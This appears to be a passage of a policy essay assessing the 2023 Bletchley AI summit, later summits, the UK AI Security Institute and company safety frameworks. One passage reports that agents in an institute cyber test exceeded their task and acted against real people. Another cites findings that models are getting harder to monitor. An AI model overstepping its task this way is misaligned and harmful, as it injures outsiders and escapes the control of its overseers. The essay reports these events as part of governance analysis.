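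### What governments pay attention to

Arvind Narayanan, whose reading of Biden's executive order helped Mowshowitz earlier, used to make the distraction argument. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, he says he was wrong and had changed his mind more than a year before the experiments appeared. He distinguishes individuals' opinions from the work of coalitions that lobby governments, and thinks the feared distraction has not happened in either case. He says that since Biden's order, safety and ethics campaigners have often benefited from each other even though they are unwilling to work together.

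Swoboda and colleagues reach a similar view by looking at what politicians did. Biden's order covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. One of the paper's authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but the examples are sound and show that politicians kept working on present harms. It is harder to know whether they would have done more without the talk of catastrophe.

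Two studies count which AI risks American officials write about. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers 684 federal documents, including proposals that never became law. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) covers reports by 18 state committees on AI. Both use the same list of risks, and the table gives some of their results.

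| Risk | Federal documents mentioning it | Federal documents covering it in detail | Share of state reports mentioning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 | 44% |
| Fraud and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 | 44% |
| Disinformation and surveillance | 130 | 50 | 50% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 | 11% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 | 16% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 | 61% |
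| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 | 0% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 | 44% |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 1 | 16% |

The fear most people associate with existential risk, an AI pursuing its own goals, takes up very little space in these documents. Federal authors mention discrimination more than twice as often. They mention weapons and dangerous capabilities more often than discrimination, which gives the charge some support if those count as frontier risks. The unions have the best grounds for complaint, because federal authors hardly mention job quality and inequality. But they mention AI with its own goals about as rarely, so it can hardly have crowded those topics out.

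These counts cannot prove or disprove displacement. Hung and colleagues pooled documents from January 2020 to January 2026, so their totals do not show whether attention to bias fell after existential risk became prominent in 2023. A language model classified the documents, and MIT, where the mapping project is based, warns that the model tends to overstate what they cover. A mention in a document also does not mean that a rule is being enforced, and neither study covers Britain.

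The state reports show that companies can be prominent even when frontier risk gets little attention. No committee raised the possibility of AI pursuing its own goals, and the reports discussed benefits in more depth than risks. Of the 35 outside participants who informed New Jersey's committee, 19 came from industry and three from civic groups. Fear of rogue AI does not explain why, across the states, labour organisations and community groups appeared on fewer panels than companies and officials did.

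## What Mowshowitz thought the summit achieved, and what followed

Mowshowitz calls the summit both a success and a disappointment, depending on what he compares it with. He thought it was "highly positive" compared with holding no summit, and it went further than he had expected. He wrote that six months earlier he would have been "thrilled" to hear that governments would promise to cooperate on frontier risks while leaving each country to handle the rest of AI in its own way. But it fell far short of what he thinks the danger requires, and his post ends by saying that much remains to be done.

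Judging the summit against no meeting at all is a weak test, because almost any meeting that does a little good would pass. Judging it against Mowshowitz's earlier expectations partly measures how gloomy he was in the spring of 2023. Only judging it against the danger shows whether governments did enough, and readers who don't share his fear that AI could kill everyone will reach a different answer.

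### What he gave the summit credit for

The summit produced a promise of two more, in South Korea and France. "Given that, I am willing to declare this a ..." Mowshowitz wrote. The governments had mostly agreed to keep talking, but two days of diplomacy could not have made AI safe, so a good deal depended on whether they would carry on. Disappointing later summits could therefore undermine his verdict.

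Mowshowitz was very glad that China took part. He wrote that cooperation between Britain and the United States was "the lowest of low-hanging fruit" and that any lasting arrangement would need China. In his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) recalled that some people had told him not to invite China and others had said China would never agree to anything. China signed the Declaration but did not join the separate agreement on testing models, which covered ten countries and the European Union.

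Mowshowitz was more guarded about the AI Safety Institute. Hogarth reported that his Taskforce had begun in June with one full-time frontier researcher and now had 150 years of combined research experience. Mowshowitz thought this sounded like a very strong team for government salaries, but wanted to see whether it could produce tangible results. He noted that executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Inflection had all publicly welcomed the institute.

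LeCun welcomed the institute, as the companies did, around the time he was accusing three of them of regulatory capture. His support counts against reading the companies' welcome as a sign that they expected little trouble from the institute. He hoped it would bring hard data to a field full of "wild speculations". Mowshowitz noted the jibe and was pleased that even LeCun wanted the evidence.

The company safety policies pleased him most. The government had sent developers 42 recommended practices and asked how they would carry them out. All the biggest developers replied, "even Meta", which he called an excellent development. He ranked Anthropic's policy first and OpenAI's second, both well ahead of the rest. He also warned that he was grading on a curve, and that a policy could be better than the others without being good enough.

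His fuller assessment, *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, is harsher. He writes that no company has anything close to a responsible policy about which models it will train. He says Anthropic has something approaching one for releasing models, if one assumes that they are safe to create and test.

Anthropic's policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. The company tests a model each time its effective computing power grows fourfold. One test uses a set of tasks to look for early signs that the model can copy itself and survive without human help. The model passes a task if it succeeds once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks triggers the next level. If Anthropic has not put that level's protections in place, it must pause training.

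Mowshowitz admired Anthropic's promise to pause and its commitment to plan its finances around a pause. His objections were mostly about what happens after a warning sign. The company can replace a test it decides was too cautious, and he worried that it would be tempted to. If a model already on sale turns out to be more capable than anyone thought, Anthropic would stop adding customers and then assess the danger. He wanted it to shut the model down before making that assessment. He also thought the company should already have defined, at least roughly, the level above the one it was preparing for.

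### What he found missing

Mowshowitz's main complaint was that the summit avoided the topic of existential risk. He accepted the Declaration's use of "catastrophic" as about the best that diplomats could have managed, but he found it "deeply disappointing" that Prime Minister Sunak, who had earlier named existential risk as a priority, did not do so in his closing speech.

Mowshowitz was right about the word but a little unfair about the substance, since Sunak told the delegates that they had examined evidence on everything from bias to "the most extreme risks of even losing control of AI completely". When a reporter later asked when people should start losing sleep over existential risk, Sunak said they shouldn't, because experts disagreed about it, but that governments should act despite the uncertainty. Mowshowitz agreed that governments should act, but didn't see why disagreement among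 experts was a reason for people not to worry.

He also noticed how little policy Britain had. The United States at least had Biden's executive order, though it had yet to become working policy. The only other policies came from the companies, and he thought only Anthropic and to some extent OpenAI were doing anything meaningful. He had no doubt that the summit had raised awareness, but he saw this as a warning sign as well as an achievement, because "raising awareness" is often a euphemism for doing nothing. He added that national security officials, whose support any serious policy would need, still worried only about misuse by foreign adversaries.

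Qiu reported that delegates also hardly discussed AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, perhaps because the agents of 2023 were mediocre. Mowshowitz called this an unfortunate oversight because he could not imagine AI continuing to advance without agents becoming ubiquitous. He was right, and within three years agents were causing trouble for the British institute.

Nearly everything on his list amounts to a complaint that the summit had not taken frontier risk seriously enough. The changes he wanted would have made the summit worse in the eyes of the open letter's signatories, unless the organisers had also given more attention to present harms.

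### Other verdicts

Hogarth claimed four breakthroughs: a global consensus that AI poses significant risks, an agreement to let governments test new models, partnerships with the United States and Singapore, and the next two summits. Mowshowitz said he would have made the same claims in Hogarth's position.

Lennart Heim, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, judged the summit against a list of aims from a workshop that he and his colleague Ben Garfinkel had held three months earlier. He found that governments had produced a joint statement, taken first steps toward new institutions, obtained commitments from companies, raised awareness and agreed to meet again. He was less sure that the summit had met the remaining aim of spreading British AI policy abroad. Heim's list is a fairer test than Hogarth's because it wasn't written to fit the results, but a well-run summit can achieve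 most of its aims without making any AI system safer.

Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a British think tank, came to a similar view in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*. He thought Sunak had met his aims, "albeit narrow ones", and that two weeks earlier the announcements would have looked like the upper end of what was plausible. But he thought Britain's influence might already have peaked.

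By far the harshest of these verdicts came from *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, published by Australia's Lowy Institute. It dismisses the Declaration as a jumble of platitudes that creates no new mechanism. Even agreement between China and the United States was hardly new, since all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, had adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. Most of the text is fairly described as platitudes, and Mowshowitz himself responded to its opening paragraphs by asking whether there was "any actual content". But he disagreed with the Lowy Institute about the paragraphs on frontier risk, where he thought the governments had made real progress.

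The Lowy Institute acknowledged that the testing agreement could have more substance if governments implemented it quickly and the companies genuinely cooperated. This is close to what Mowshowitz wanted from the Taskforce.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), a Cambridge researcher on extreme risks, took a position in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* that both Mowshowitz and the unions could partly accept. He welcomed the international consensus on frontier AI, but found that the company policies lacked key details. He also warned that the new focus must not detract from work on the harms that existing systems do to vulnerable people.

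### Seoul, Paris and Delhi

Mowshowitz wrote in 2023 that he wouldn't be surprised if, in five years, people saw Bletchley as a watershed, or if they said nothing important had happened there. Three of those years have now passed. South Korea and France held the summits they had promised, though the French one took place in February 2025 instead of 2024.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the UK government announced that 16 companies had promised to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their frontier models. They included Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024), which drew on a British government statement, presented the agreement as building on the consensus at Bletchley. This is plausible, because seven developers had published policies for Bletchley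 and Seoul extended the practice to more companies. Governments also aimed to develop proposals on severe risks in time for the French meeting, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

The summit series changed direction in Paris, where France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and the American vice president, JD Vance, told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Sixty countries, including China, signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but Britain and the United States refused, according to *Nobody wants to talk about AI safety*. The British think tank RUSI had expected Paris to continue the work begun at Bletchley, but wrote in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that the meeting had revealed "deep fractures".

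Mowshowitz was furious about the Paris summit. In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* he calls the earlier meetings perhaps the most promising route to international coordination on safety, and writes that "that dream seems to be dead". He considered the Paris statement a betrayal of Bletchley and Seoul because it left out catastrophic risk and even the commitments already made. Towards the end of the post, however, he says he does not think all future cooperation is dead. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, welcomed the end of the safety agenda.

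Mowshowitz made a capture charge of his own about the Paris summit. He wrote that the French government had been "completely regulatorily captured" by Mistral, a French AI company, and was repeating its talking points. His evidence was thin. He quoted a journalist who pointed out that Cédric O, whom the journalist called a co-founder of Mistral, used to work with President Macron. The open letter had made the same kind of charge, agenda capture, about Bletchley, and Mowshowitz had not examined it there. He evidently accepts that a company can influence a summit through the host government, but he finds this easier to believe when the company wants less regulation.

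Vance made the charge about barriers to entry in his speech, telling governments to be suspicious when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules. Mowshowitz replied that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon had all vehemently opposed the relevant rules, both publicly and privately. Readers can check the companies' public statements but have to take his word for the private opposition.

Paris is also a rough test of the displacement claim. The French organisers put jobs, sustainability and public infrastructure at the centre of the meeting and left frontier risk out of the statement, yet AI Now still complained of closed doors. Removing frontier risk from the agenda did not give the critics of Bletchley the influence they wanted. This suggests that fear of extinction was not the main thing keeping them out, though one summit can't prove much and the new American administration made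 this one unusual.

The next summit, in Delhi in February 2026, was open to far more people. Ó hÉigeartaigh reported more than 300,000 participants and the best turnout from poorer countries he had seen at any such event. But another attendee said ambassadors there were angry that a handful of companies were deciding the future while their own countries had no say.

Mowshowitz thought the Delhi summit would have been a great event if AI were not going to advance much further. He was struck that Altman and Amodei would not hold hands for a photograph. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had been at both summits, remembered company leaders at Bletchley talking to one another at length and, at least in private, jointly calling for new safeguards. China, whose involvement in 2023 had greatly pleased Mowshowitz, was almost absent from Delhi.

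Switzerland will hold the fifth summit in Geneva in June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026). *Switzerland to Host 2027 World AI Summit in Geneva* (2026) lists its themes as trustworthy, inclusive and human-centred AI, which seem closer to those of Paris than of Bletchley. The series of summits, which Mowshowitz counted as Bletchley's main achievement, has survived but no longer does what he valued it for.

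### The institute's record

The British institute has done better. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, and the UK government's *AI Security Institute* (2025) confirms that it tests leading systems before and after their release. It was still doing so in December 2026. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on pre-release tests to warn that developers are losing some of their ability to monitor what their models do.

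This is the clearest case of governments and companies keeping a Bletchley promise, but the summit deserves only part of the credit. Several companies had promised the Taskforce early access to their models in June 2023, and Sunak had announced the institute a week before the summit began. The summit added a public agreement on testing and a partnership with the new American institute. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* also records a partnership with Singapore.

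The institute's work has also shown why agents deserved more attention in 2023. In August 2026 it disclosed that agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. The institute had given the agents internet access to imitate the tools of a real attacker. It stopped its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it could resume most of its work by the start of October.

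British legislation has lagged behind the testing. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, reportedly said that Britain would force companies to hand over their models for testing. That December the government was still describing an approach in which existing regulators look at how people use AI in particular settings. This is roughly the policy of regulating applications that Mowshowitz argued against in 2023.

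### The company policies become law

By the time of the Paris summit, all the major Western developers had published safety frameworks, and Mowshowitz thought they would probably be the summits' concrete legacy. He still found large differences between them. The table compares his opinion of four companies' policies after Bletchley with what he wrote in February 2025.

| Company | After Bletchley | February 2025 |
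|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Some good ideas, nothing concrete | An incremental improvement |
| Microsoft | Treated the matter as someone else's department | Better than he expected, but weak on who decides |
| Amazon | Treated the matter as someone else's department | Strong on security, vague about catastrophic risks |
| Meta | Politely declined to act responsibly | Full of disdain for the whole exercise |

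Mowshowitz liked that Microsoft's framework defines a dangerously autonomous model as one that can do several days' worth of general human work unaided, or nearly all coding tasks at an expert's level. But he could see nothing that would in practice stop Microsoft's managers from getting around their own rules if they decided to.

He thought voluntary promises could work, but only if there were few enough developers to hold responsible, the developers were willing to cooperate, outsiders could see what they were doing, and governments were ready to step in. In early 2025 he thought only the first condition was roughly met.

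American states have since supplied some of the rest. California has required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, and New York will from 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's law also protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report serious incidents, while New York's will give them 72 hours.

State legislators passed both laws and no summit required them to, so the laws can't simply be credited to Bletchley. The summits may have made the legislators' task easier, since most of the large developers had by then promised to publish such a document. In 2023 Mowshowitz hoped that publishing the policies would let people push for governments to "enshrine progress", and the two states have done roughly that.

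In February 2026 Mowshowitz called the two laws marginally helpful but very watered down, and California's fines "laughably small". He did point out that the Californian law makes it illegal for a company to violate its own safety policy. But the company writes that policy, so it can limit its obligations by promising little.
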